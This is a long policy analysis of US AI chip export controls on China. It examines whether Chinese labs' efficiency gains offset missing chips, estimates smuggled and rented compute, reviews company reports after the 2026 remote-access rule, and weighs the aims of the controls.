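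Kimi K3 is a poor example of efficiency by this comparison. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as Claude Opus 4.8 if that model has about 1.5 trillion, as the blogger scaling01 infers from a remark by the chief executive of the coding company Cursor. Scaling01 also judges that K3 generally needs more reasoning than American models to reach its answers.

Developers with little money are a closer comparison for the Chinese start-ups. According to Epoch AI, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit organisation, trained Olmo 3 on a sixth as many tokens as the best open models of its size, and Olmo 3 outperformed them on several benchmarks. For models of equal size, a sixth of the tokens means about a sixth of the training compute. That saving is close to the top of the Exponential View range, and Ai2 had unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. Ai2 used distillation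 as part of its method, so its new techniques alone saved less.

Mistral, which also faced no controls, is a counterexample. Its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 in May 2025, while DeepSeek's updated V3 had scored 136.5 in March and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 139.4 in April. The difference from DeepSeek is well within the margin of error, but Alibaba's lead is more substantial. Mistral does not disclose how much compute it used, so its model may have been weaker simply because it was trained with less.

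On this evidence, a shortage of money or a decision to build a small model can produce the kind of efficiency that people credit to the controls. Mistral's result suggests that a shortage of compute alone is not enough. A stronger study would compare Chinese laboratories from 2022 onward with several unrestricted developers whose compute budgets are known, to see whether the Chinese laboratories pulled ahead after each tightening of the rules.

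## What happened when the chip supply changed

Chinese access to chips has changed several times since 2022, on known dates, so researchers can compare what companies did before and after each change. This gives some evidence of what a Chinese developer would have done with more chips, which comparisons between laboratories cannot show. The changes are only rough natural experiments, because each one affected every Chinese laboratory at once and companies often saw it coming.

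The competing explanations predict different things:

- If efficiency gains fully make up for missing chips, tighter controls should not delay models or force companies to ration their services.
- If the gains make up for only some of the missing chips, tightening should cause delays, though shorter ones than the loss of chips alone would suggest.
- If scarcity makes efficiency improve faster, Chinese methods should gain on methods elsewhere some time after each tightening.
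- If laboratories can get chips anyway, a new rule should change little.

A delayed model would count against full replacement, but not against the idea that scarcity speeds up research.

### How many chips the laboratories had

Legal purchases alone were large. In August 2023, four Chinese companies bought 100,000 A800s, which together had enough arithmetic speed for about 15 simultaneous training runs like DeepSeek-V3's. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia sold around a million H20s in 2024.

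Estimates of smuggling vary widely. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. An H100 does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as an H20, so if all 140,000 were H100s, they matched about 940,000 H20s. Smugglers may have brought in nearly as much computing speed for training as Nvidia legally sold to China that year.

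Some individual cases are also large. Kumar and Sahu report in *From Chips to LLMs* that in March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China. If each eight-chip server cost $300,000 to $400,000, the servers would have contained 50,000 to 67,000 chips.

A researcher interviewed by Bloomberg estimated that AI compute inside China was split roughly equally between Chinese-made chips, legally imported chips, and smuggled chips. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), which summarises the broadcast, notes that the estimate is uncertain, especially for smuggling. The researcher thought smuggling had peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025. Either enforcement then improved or smugglers got better at hiding shipments, though rising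 prices for controlled chips in China suggest that supply did fall.

Rented chips are even harder to count, because they never cross the Chinese border. When the United States restricted renting in November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security did not estimate how much compute the rule would affect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* provides an indirect estimate, calculating that cutting off remote access, smuggling and H200 sales together would double the national compute gap in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. If American capacity is the same in both cases, those three routes together would supply about half of the compute available to Chinese firms.

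Even the number of chips at one company is uncertain. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. If 20,000 of them were H100s or H800s and the rest were H20s, their combined arithmetic speed equaled that of about 25,000 H100s. But according to the leaked minutes from May 2026, DeepSeek had 20,000 H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months, which would mean it had fewer than 10,000 in March. DeepSeek was asking investors for money to buy compute, so it had a reason to give a low figure.

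These uncertainties affect the earlier estimate of Chinese efficiency. If the tenfold compute gap used in that estimate left out all smuggled chips, and these make up a third of the Chinese total, the true gap is 6.7-fold and the efficiency advantage falls from 2.3 times to 1.5 times. Comparisons of single training runs avoid this problem if the developer reported its compute honestly.

### The end of H800 sales in October 2023

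The Commerce Department announced its ban on the A800 and H800 on 17 October 2023 and within a week told Nvidia to stop shipments immediately. The *Financial Times* had reported in August that the four companies had also ordered $4 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery in 2024. At the A800's price of about $10,000, that would have been about 400,000 chips.

No wave of delayed models followed the ban. DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, V3 that December and R1 in January 2025. Kumar and Sahu write that DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on H800s it had stockpiled before the restrictions tightened. Moonshot released Kimi K2, also trained on H800s, in July 2025, 21 months after the ban. The laboratories were still using the banned chips, so these models do not show that efficiency replaced those chips.

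A sales ban takes effect gradually because a company keeps the chips it already has. If the compute used for frontier models grows 4.5-fold a year, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips falls behind by a factor of 2.1 after six months and 5.8 after 14 months, when DeepSeek released V3. Liang Wenfeng complained in July 2024, nine months after the ban, that chip bans were DeepSeek's main problem. Such a shortage would have been growing at that time.

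The ban may not have led to latent attention, which appeared in V2 seven months later. The H20, the main Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could still buy legally, is poorly suited to latent attention, and DeepSeek may have started work on the method before the ban.

### The H20 ban and its reversal in 2025

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or link bandwidth. This closed the gap that the 2023 rule had left by setting no limit on memory bandwidth. Nvidia reported that it could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the next. At $12,000 to $15,000 per chip, the combined $10.5 billion equals 700,000 to 875,000 H20s.

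Chinese laboratories kept releasing models, including Kimi K2 and an improved Qwen3-235B in July and DeepSeek-V3.1 in August. But the H20 is mainly useful for inference, so losing it should have affected how many users a company could serve more than how soon it could finish a model. Most of these models also depended on chips the laboratories already had.

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed the successor to R1 after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, which Chinese authorities had encouraged it to use. The company then went back to Nvidia chips for training. The delay shows how hard it was to replace Nvidia's chips for training, but both American controls and pressure from Beijing contributed to it.

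The US government reversed its policy in July and approved H20 sales in August. Security experts and former officials from the first Trump administration called the move "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Phenomenal World, 2025). The approval made little difference. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s, or around 4,000 chips, in the quarter that ended in October.

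### The H200 and Beijing's objections

In December 2025, the Trump administration decided to allow sales of the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. On 13 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Kumar and Sahu report that ten approved Chinese companies could each buy up to 75,000 H200s, or 750,000 in all.

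They call this concession marginal compared with American data centres, but it was large by Chinese standards. In an analysis for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Feith estimates Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. A B300 does about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H200, so the full quota would have equalled 300,000 B300s, or two to five times Huawei's output.

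Beijing turned most of this down. In January it ordered a block on H200 imports and told companies not to buy the chip unless necessary. On 22 April, Lutnick said that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China. Some deliveries may have begun later. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, mentions a halt in Nvidia's Hopper shipments and companies that had planned to use H200s for inference.

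The Chinese government refused the H200s, but Chinese laboratories told Nathan Lambert that they would obviously buy more Nvidia chips if they could. Refusing the chips would have done China little harm if efficiency had fully replaced them, but a government that wants to create a market for Huawei might also accept slower progress in AI for a few years. The refusal is therefore better evidence of Beijing's priorities than of how many chips the laboratories needed.

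It also cannot show whether efficiency research slows when chips become plentiful, since few of the chips arrived. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a slightly better test. Moonshot reportedly trained the model on Blackwell chips and still reported a gain in efficiency, so better chips evidently did not stop the company from trying to improve efficiency.

### The rule against renting chips abroad

By 2026, Chinese laboratories were training many of their best models on Blackwell chips accessed through partners abroad. On 16 November, the United States restricted this access too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls.

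According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to a total processing performance of more than 12 million. That limit equals about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster 2.7 times the limit. On 760 chips, the training would have taken five months instead of eight weeks.

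The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-headquartered companies. It makes foreign factories harder for Chinese chip designers to use, so it affects domestic chips as well as rented ones.

The licence requirement took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with enough compute to need a licence have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers.

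### What Chinese companies reported

Tencent reported its results on 18 November, a day before the rule took effect. Its president, Martin Lau, said the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, expected no effect on the cloud business, which mainly runs inference and could run it on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips (Ganglani, 2026, in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*).

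Lau also said that Tencent's computing efficiency was rising quickly every year and that training its current model, Hy4, had already been highly efficient, according to TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026). He still expected the next model to be delayed. This is direct evidence against the idea that efficiency gains can fully replace chips, at least for training and in the short run.

However, the delay was only a forecast, and no model was late yet. According to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the results, Tencent released a preview of Hy3 in late April and the full model in July, then a preview of Hy4 on 28 August and the full model on 4 November. The full Hy4 release came only two weeks before Lau spoke. At that pace, investors expected Hy5 around the end of the year or early in 2027.

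Tencent was also renting out more of its GPU capacity, and revenue from this rose by more than 30% from the previous quarter. Mitchell said that the number of tokens a fixed set of GPUs could generate had risen dramatically in recent months. The commentary concludes that better inference had left Tencent with spare capacity. If so, the company was short of chips for training while having spare chips for inference. Efficiency gains in one do not necessarily free up chips suitable for the other.

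Alibaba reported the next day that its AI cloud revenue had grown by 53% over the year, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, now expected cloud growth of 30% to 45% in 2027, recovering to 50% or more by 2028. If growth would otherwise have stayed at 53%, cloud revenue would be 5% to 15% lower after a year. Wu cited the new rule and uncertainty about supplies, and said Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and investment (饶, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, 2026). One of these targets was to have more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032 (Caixin, *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏*, 2026).

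Wu said it was too early to tell how the rule would affect Alibaba's Qwen models. He claimed that chips from T-Head, the company's chip division, could already train very large models, but he did not expect their production to ramp up until 2027 or 2028. EconoTimes reported that Z.ai delayed its next model because of the restrictions, but its only source was reporting cited in the Bloomberg broadcast.

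DeepSeek's limits on free users are the clearest sign of rationing, but the new rule did not cause them. Users reported the limits on 15 November (TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints*, 2026), four days before the rule took effect. Some used up their daily allowance in less than two hours. DeepSeek also cut the maximum message length to about 40,000 characters and stopped users from continuing some long conversations after a few days of inactivity (Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*).

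Rising demand is a better explanation for DeepSeek's limits on free users. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, weekly use of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rose from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in mid-November, according to Yicai's *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026). DeepSeek's service had also failed at least five times since the start of October, once for five hours. The company had cut the cost of each token sharply but still ran short of chips because use grew faster than its capacity. Earlier controls may have kept that capacity low, but we can't tell from the limits by how much.

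### Why a company might blame chips

American rules are a convenient explanation for bad news. Tencent's revenue was below market expectations, and its new AI products lowered its operating profit by 15.2 billion yuan ($2.3 billion) in the quarter. Alibaba was spending far more cash than it took in, and blaming a cut in planned investment on a change in American policy is easier than telling investors that the returns are in doubt. DeepSeek offered no paid plan for its app, but developers had found code on its website that seemed to refer to one. Limits on free users could also prepare them for such a plan.

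But companies also had reasons to play down the damage. A listed company that announces a delayed model risks a lower share price. Alibaba plans to list T-Head in Hong Kong, so Wu has a reason to praise its chips. His admission that growth would slow is therefore more credible than his claim that T-Head's chips were ready to train the largest models.

Tencent's spending supports its account. The company went from 146.9 billion yuan of net cash at the end of March to 13.7 billion yuan of net debt at the end of September, mainly because it paid for compute in advance. It would be unlikely to spend this much on compute if better methods could have supplied the same capability. After the rule, Mitchell said that Tencent was withdrawing from some of these prepaid contracts.

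### How long the effects take to appear

A laboratory that loses a rental contract loses that capacity at once, whereas laboratories kept their stockpiled H800s after October 2023 and fell behind only as others bought newer chips. This may be why Tencent expected a delay within months, while Chinese companies kept releasing models trained on H800s for almost two years after the ban. Even so, many existing rental contracts can run until at least February 2027, so most of the compute was probably still available when the companies spoke.

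Chinese chips are unlikely to fill the gap quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Huawei would produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on very optimistic assumptions about its factories. Lau still expected the controls to speed up the development of Chinese chips, and experts told AFP that the controls give Beijing more reason to support those chips (*US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs*, 2026). As with Indian cotton, much of the response may go into making the chips usable.

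Forecasters expect Chinese models to fall further behind. Ahmed reported that the lag could reach nine months, and Tao cites a CNBC report that the performance gap could widen through 2027. Before the rule, the gap had been narrowing. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). China Daily's figure for October was about 3%.

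Under the assumptions of the earlier effective compute calculation, each doubling of the compute gap should add roughly 3.3 months to the lag. The table starts from a lag of seven months.

| Change in the compute gap | Chinese efficiency gain relative to the United States | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7.0 months |
| 1.5 times as large | None | 8.9 months |
| Twice as large | None | 10.3 months |
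| Twice as large | 1.5-fold | 8.4 months |
| Twice as large | 2-fold | 7.0 months |

If strict enforcement doubles the compute gap, as Rhodium Group calculates, and the lag stays at seven months, Chinese laboratories will have doubled their relative efficiency or found help elsewhere, for example through distillation. A lag of about nine months could mean that the compute gap grew by half and relative efficiency did not change, or that the gap doubled and greater efficiency made up part of the difference. Telling these apart will require knowing how much rented compute the laboratories lost.

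The rule is only a few weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether tighter limits will bring new efficiency gains. Researchers need time to find and test a method, and a large training run can take another three months. Most models that come out in early 2027 will reflect decisions made before November 2026. DeepSeek had already begun releasing software for Huawei's chips in September, so its release of such software in December 2026 is weak evidence of a response to the rule. The lag in late 2027 will be a better test, unless Washington or Beijing changes the chip supply again before then.

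## Whether efficiency gains weaken the case for controls

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within about two weeks commentators had drawn opposite conclusions about the export controls. Some said Chinese engineers had learned to manage without the missing chips because of the controls, so Washington should relax the controls. Others said that if engineers can get more out of every chip, withholding each chip matters more. The two sides disagreed about what would have happened without the controls and about what the controls are for.

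### The argument that controls backfire

John Villasenor made the case most plainly in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). "Scarcity fosters innovation", he wrote. American companies with plenty of compute feel less pressure to use it well, while DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not win by filling more buildings with chips. He concluded that the controls may be accelerating Chinese AI, which follows only if four things are true:

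1. The shortage of chips produced the efficiency.
2. The efficiency would not have come otherwise.
3. It makes up for the chips that China lost.
4. It lasts, and it spreads among Chinese laboratories.

Villasenor argues that scarcity produced the efficiency and cites DeepSeek's technical report on V3 as evidence, but few of the methods in the report respond specifically to the H800's slow links. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) adds that American companies also keep optimising within fixed compute budgets, which is how they produce small models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Villasenor could reply that a shortage of chips makes every saving more attractive, but a shortage of money has the same effect.

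Supporters of the controls disagree about how much the controls drove DeepSeek's efficiency gains. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) accepts that they forced DeepSeek to search for tricks. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he thinks they were not the main cause, because DeepSeek had a moderate to large number of chips and was not much more constrained than American companies. If he is right, DeepSeek's V3 model is poor evidence of the effects of chip scarcity, good or bad.

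Amodei also argues that DeepSeek's efficiency gains would have come anyway. He guesses that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost a third to a quarter as much by the time DeepSeek trained V3. He judges V3 to be weaker than Sonnet by about a factor of two in compute, so a total saving of about eightfold would have been normal. Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3's $5.6 million was a saving of about fivefold. On the slower estimate, in which the compute required halves every eight months, the normal saving would be four- to sixfold, so V3 was still about on trend. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, but this conclusion does not depend much on his guess about the rate.

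But a Chinese laboratory that reaches the trend may have improved faster than the trend to get there. In July 2024, Liang Wenfeng said that the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones. If that was true of DeepSeek, the company closed most of the gap in five months. Chip scarcity could explain this, but so could copying American methods, and Liang's figure was a rough guess. Nobody has shown that the efficiency depended on the controls, but Amodei's trend does not rule it out.

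The claim that efficiency makes up for the lost chips is the weakest of the four. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would be better off giving up over 90% of their compute. RAND argues that if less compute led to better innovation, start-ups would lead the field. RAND's argument goes too far, since a start-up can get more out of each chip and still have a worse model. But the backfire argument is about how good Chinese models are, so the relevant measure is total effective compute. Tencent's forecast that its next model would be late, despite rapid gains in efficiency, is also evidence against the claim that efficiency fully replaces the lost chips.

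Villasenor's argument can hold even if controls set China back in the short run, as long as the benefit outlasts the chip shortage. He expects China to make its own leading-edge chips eventually and then combine them with the efficient methods it developed without them. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Strategic Stalemates*, argue that controls often speed this up by encouraging Chinese self-reliance and research. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little evidence, past or present, that performance gaps caused by export controls last long. But it projects that Huawei's output will fall further behind Nvidia's by 2027, so the shortage could last for years.

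David Feith, a former US official now at the Hudson Institute, rejects the idea that controls drive self-reliance. In his Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026), he argues that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls. These examples show that China can pursue self-reliance without being cut off, but not that cutting it off makes no difference. Chinese developers' work on Huawei's chips suggests that controls do make a difference. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* observed in early 2025 that American policy already accepted faster Chinese self-reliance as a tradeoff.

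DeepSeek publishes its methods, which is a bigger problem for Villasenor's argument. If the methods remain useful, American laboratories can use them too, so they would give China no advantage when it eventually has enough chips.

The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that controls slow Chinese AI by less than the number of missing chips would suggest, but not the stronger conclusion that they speed it up.

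In a variant of the argument, the benefit to American laboratories is a harm, because faster AI progress is bad if AI is dangerous. In *Archimedes's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Archimedes suggests that Chinese laboratories short of compute work on efficiency and publish the results, which American laboratories then use at a larger scale, so the controls would speed up AI everywhere. A commenter doubts this, because compute for experiments is one of the main drivers of algorithmic progress, so taking chips away from Chinese researchers could prevent more discoveries than it encourages.

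### When weaker chips are good enough

Another objection to the controls applies whether or not chip scarcity caused the efficiency gains. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that better software keeps making weaker chips sufficient, so hardware thresholds lose their effect over time. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model from November 2024 that Tencent trained on H20s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China.

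Tencent used a 16-bit number format that Google introduced, Microsoft's software for spreading a model across many chips, and mixture of experts. None of these techniques came from the controls. Gupta and colleagues note that American universities use the same techniques because they can't get the best chips either. This is evidence against the claim that the controls produced the efficiency, and it supports the claim that anyone with permitted chips can benefit from these techniques.

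Gupta and colleagues understate the performance gap between the H20 and the H100. They put the H20 at three quarters of the H100's performance, but it does 16-bit arithmetic less than a sixth as fast. At equal utilisation, a company would need about 67,000 H20s to do the work of 10,000 H100s. Hunyuan-Large therefore shows that a rich company can train a good model on permitted chips if it buys enough of them.

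As methods improve, fewer H20s will be needed to train a model of a given quality. But the same methods allow a company with H100s to train a better model. Whether the weaker chip is sufficient depends on whether the goal is to reach a fixed level of capability or to keep up with the best models.

### Efficiency as a multiplier

The main counterargument is that efficiency multiplies whatever compute a laboratory has. Amodei calls an improvement of this kind a "compute multiplier". A method with a multiplier of 2 lets a company get the results of a $10 million training run for $5 million. He argues that companies still spend as much as before, or more, to train smarter models because better models are so valuable. He therefore expected both American and Chinese laboratories to use DeepSeek's innovations in training runs costing billions.

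When both sides adopt the same method, a tenfold gap in physical compute therefore stays a tenfold gap in effective compute.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguished two effects of efficiency gains before DeepSeek became famous. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same spending buys a better model. In the paper's framework, a large investor reaches a new capability first, followed by a smaller company and eventually an individual. By then the large investor has reached more advanced capabilities.

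The backfire argument relies on the access effect, and the multiplier argument relies on the performance effect. The same gain in efficiency produces both effects, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

The model assumes that everyone benefits equally from new methods. Pilz and colleagues expect leading companies to gain more in practice, because they keep many discoveries secret while using what others publish. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* adds that even a leader can benefit greatly from shared knowledge, since it is unlikely to discover everything first.

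Gains that depend on scale could widen the gap further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a developer's compute limits the quality of the algorithms it can use. If the quality of algorithms rises from 1 to 5, a laboratory with 10 units of compute goes from a capability of 10 to 50, while a laboratory with 1 unit stays at 1.

But the same paper suggests that existing methods may favour large scale because developers were scaling up when they invented them. Laboratories that cannot scale up might invent methods that work best at small scale. Such induced innovation would help China more than the United States, and this is one of the better arguments Villasenor could still make. The small experiments by Sanderson and colleagues found some methods of each kind, so they don't settle which is more common.

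The Foundation for American Innovation compares chips with oil, arguing that if Henry Ford had found a way to make cars go ten times as far on the same fuel, large oil reserves would have become more valuable. That is true only if people respond by driving more than ten times as far. Amodei's account of how companies spend their savings suggests that demand responds in a similar way in training. It does not always do so in inference. For example, Tencent's better inference software appears to have left it with spare chips, which it rented out.

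### A fixed capability and a moving frontier

Efficiency gains can bring a dangerous capability within China's reach sooner, even if China stays just as far behind the frontier. Suppose training a model with this capability takes 1,000 units of compute with today's methods. The United States has 100 units, while China has 10 under the controls and would have 40 without them. These amounts stay fixed, and both countries share all new methods.

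*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, the compute needed after t years is 1,000/3^t. China reaches the capability when this falls to 10, which takes ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years. The last two rows of the table cover the case where scarcity makes methods improve faster.

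| Case | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute gap | United States reaches the capability | China reaches it | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 3-fold | 2.5 | Month 25 | Month 35 | 10 months |
| Controls, no extra efficiency | 3-fold | 10 | Month 25 | Month 50 | 25 months |
| Controls, faster efficiency gains | 4-fold | 10 | Month 20 | Month 40 | 20 months |
| Controls, much faster efficiency gains | 5-fold | 10 | Month 17 | Month 34 | 17 months |

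If efficiency improves fourfold a year, the controls delay China by 5 months rather than 15. If it improves fivefold, China gets the capability a month earlier than it would have without controls, even though it is four times as far behind in compute. Whether the controls succeeded would then depend on whether the US government wanted to delay the capability or lengthen its lead, which grew from 10 months to 17.

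The fivefold case is unlikely. To cancel the delay, the controls would have to raise the worldwide rate of improvement from 3-fold to about 4.8-fold a year, and no evidence on Chinese research suggests an effect that large. A smaller increase would be enough for a more distant capability, because faster progress compounds while the loss of chips in this example happens only once. If the capability needed 100,000 units, the break-even rate would be about 3.6-fold a year. In practice, though, the compute gap may keep growing, which would make the controls more effective than in the table.

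The result also depends on whether Chinese laboratories publish their methods. If American laboratories couldn't use the new methods in the fivefold case, they would still reach the capability in month 25, and their lead would be only 9 months. Publication therefore protects the American lead, though it also brings the capability forward in both countries.

### What the controls are meant to achieve

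Much of the disagreement is about aims. Four of them come up repeatedly, and efficiency affects each differently.

Efficiency gains weaken the case for controls most when the aim is to **delay a dangerous capability**. Pilz and colleagues expect such capabilities to appear first at large developers, then spread as training gets cheaper. A delay is still useful if people use the time to prepare, for example by having stronger models find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Preparation may work less well in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

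Some dangerous tools may need too little compute for chip controls to matter. Pilz and colleagues put AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, at 10^20 operations and warn that similar tools could help people design biological weapons. A single H20 running at 40% of its peak speed could do that many operations in about 20 days. For larger models, any delay caused by the controls ends for everyone once a developer releases the trained parameters. The Foundation for American Innovation, which wants stricter controls, accepts that models at the level of the 2024 frontier "will diffuse by default" and recommends defending against their misuse.

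The multiplier argument fits best with the aim of **keeping a lead**. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about advanced AI rather than semiconductors, and Amodei wants democracies to have better models than China does. An efficiency gain that both sides share does not reduce a lead measured in effective compute, although the table shows that faster progress can shorten the lead measured in months. A lead is also worth less where performance is close to a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where the best systems already had error rates of about 1 in 1,000. Surveillance was one of the concerns behind the 2022 rule, but a better face recognition model would add little to what Chinese police can already do.

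For **limiting military use**, whether efficiency gains weaken the case for controls depends on the task. Gupta and colleagues note that a model for spotting illegal fishing boats can also identify warships, and such a model does not need a frontier training run. Hacking requires a more capable model, and Kimi K3's poor results at it suggest that a lag of several months can matter a great deal. Pilz and colleagues add that a small advantage can be decisive when two systems compete directly. Amodei says that he wants to prevent China from gaining military dominance and that everyone should be able to enjoy AI's benefits. Chip controls cannot precisely separate military uses from beneficial ones, because hospitals and armies use the same chips.

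If the main goal is **limiting mass deployment**, inference efficiency matters more than training efficiency. If each answer takes a quarter of the chip time, China can run four times as many copies of a model on the same chips. That defeats controls meant to keep Chinese use below a fixed amount, such as the amount needed to monitor every phone call, but not controls meant to keep it below American use, since American companies can make the same savings. Demand can also grow faster than the savings, as it did when DeepSeek limited its free users.

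The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) opposes the controls partly on the grounds that the AI race has no finish line. It cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that a country gains more from using a technology throughout its economy than from inventing it first. But Ding's argument could equally support controls, because widespread use of AI takes a lot of inference compute. The Foundation for American Innovation makes that case, arguing that China's reliance on stockpiled chips and foreign cloud providers limits how widely it can deploy AI.

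### Whether a lead would last

The value of a lead also depends on whether AI will soon do much of the research that improves AI. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027 and require millions of chips. He argues that if China cannot get that many, only the United States and its allies will have such AI, at least temporarily. He thinks they might then use it to build still better AI and make their lead last.

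Using AI to do research can widen the leader's advantage only if the leader keeps its new methods to itself. Suppose both sides would normally improve their methods threefold a year, but the American laboratory's AI researchers raise its rate to tenfold. After a year, a tenfold gap in effective compute grows to 33-fold without either side buying a chip. If the methods leak immediately, the gap stays at tenfold. Epoch AI likewise expects that leading companies could pull further ahead by running more of the best models on their own research. In April 2026, it thought the benefit was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and that this would probably change within a few years.

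*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points to a limit on efficiency gains that favours whoever has more chips. If better algorithms need more compute to produce gains, a sudden leap in algorithms will have its full effect only after the developer has built up that compute. A Chinese laboratory that obtained the new methods could not make full use of them without that compute.

China might also steal a finished model instead of the methods. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong discussion, raises this as an objection to Amodei, since several countries could probably steal the first such models almost immediately. One response is that China would still have too little inference compute to compete. On that view, chip controls remain useful even if controls on knowledge fail, but efficient inference becomes much more important because it determines how many copies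 of the stolen model China can run.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) says that AI progress has levelled off and that looser controls therefore make sense. It takes its framework from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who argue that the right policy depends on whether AI accelerates toward superintelligence or levels off. They favour very strict controls if it accelerates.

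That premise was wrong, since American models improved faster than their previous trend in early 2026 on Epoch AI's index. By June, Feith was pointing to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning. However, rapid progress does not by itself show that a lead will compound. Laboratories could all improve quickly while copying from each other, and the leader would then stay only months ahead. By December 2026, Rhodium Group was describing recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as the central issue in the debate over the controls.

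If a lead in AI will soon compound, the next two or three years matter most. Huawei can't replace Nvidia's chips in that time, so any boost the controls give Chinese chipmaking would come too late to change the outcome. If it won't compound, a 17-month lead is worth only what the United States can do with it, while lost sales and stronger Chinese competitors may last much longer. In a CSIS analysis, *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) takes this longer view and concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Amodei could agree with that about an ordinary technology, but he expects the delay to fall in the years when AI begins to improve itself.

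## Policy choices and their projected effects

On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes three chip measures and that the House could vote on it within days. The measures are not yet law. One would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, another would require businesses to track their chips, and the third, the MATCH Act, would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

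Washington could also sell China more chips, or rent them out under supervision. Each choice relies on an assumption about efficiency that its supporters seldom state.

### Selling older or weakened chips

A government can let companies sell China chips that are a step or two below the best. American firms earn revenue, Chinese programmers keep writing for Nvidia's software, and Huawei loses customers. The policy assumes that better methods will not make the weaker chips good enough for the uses Washington worries about.

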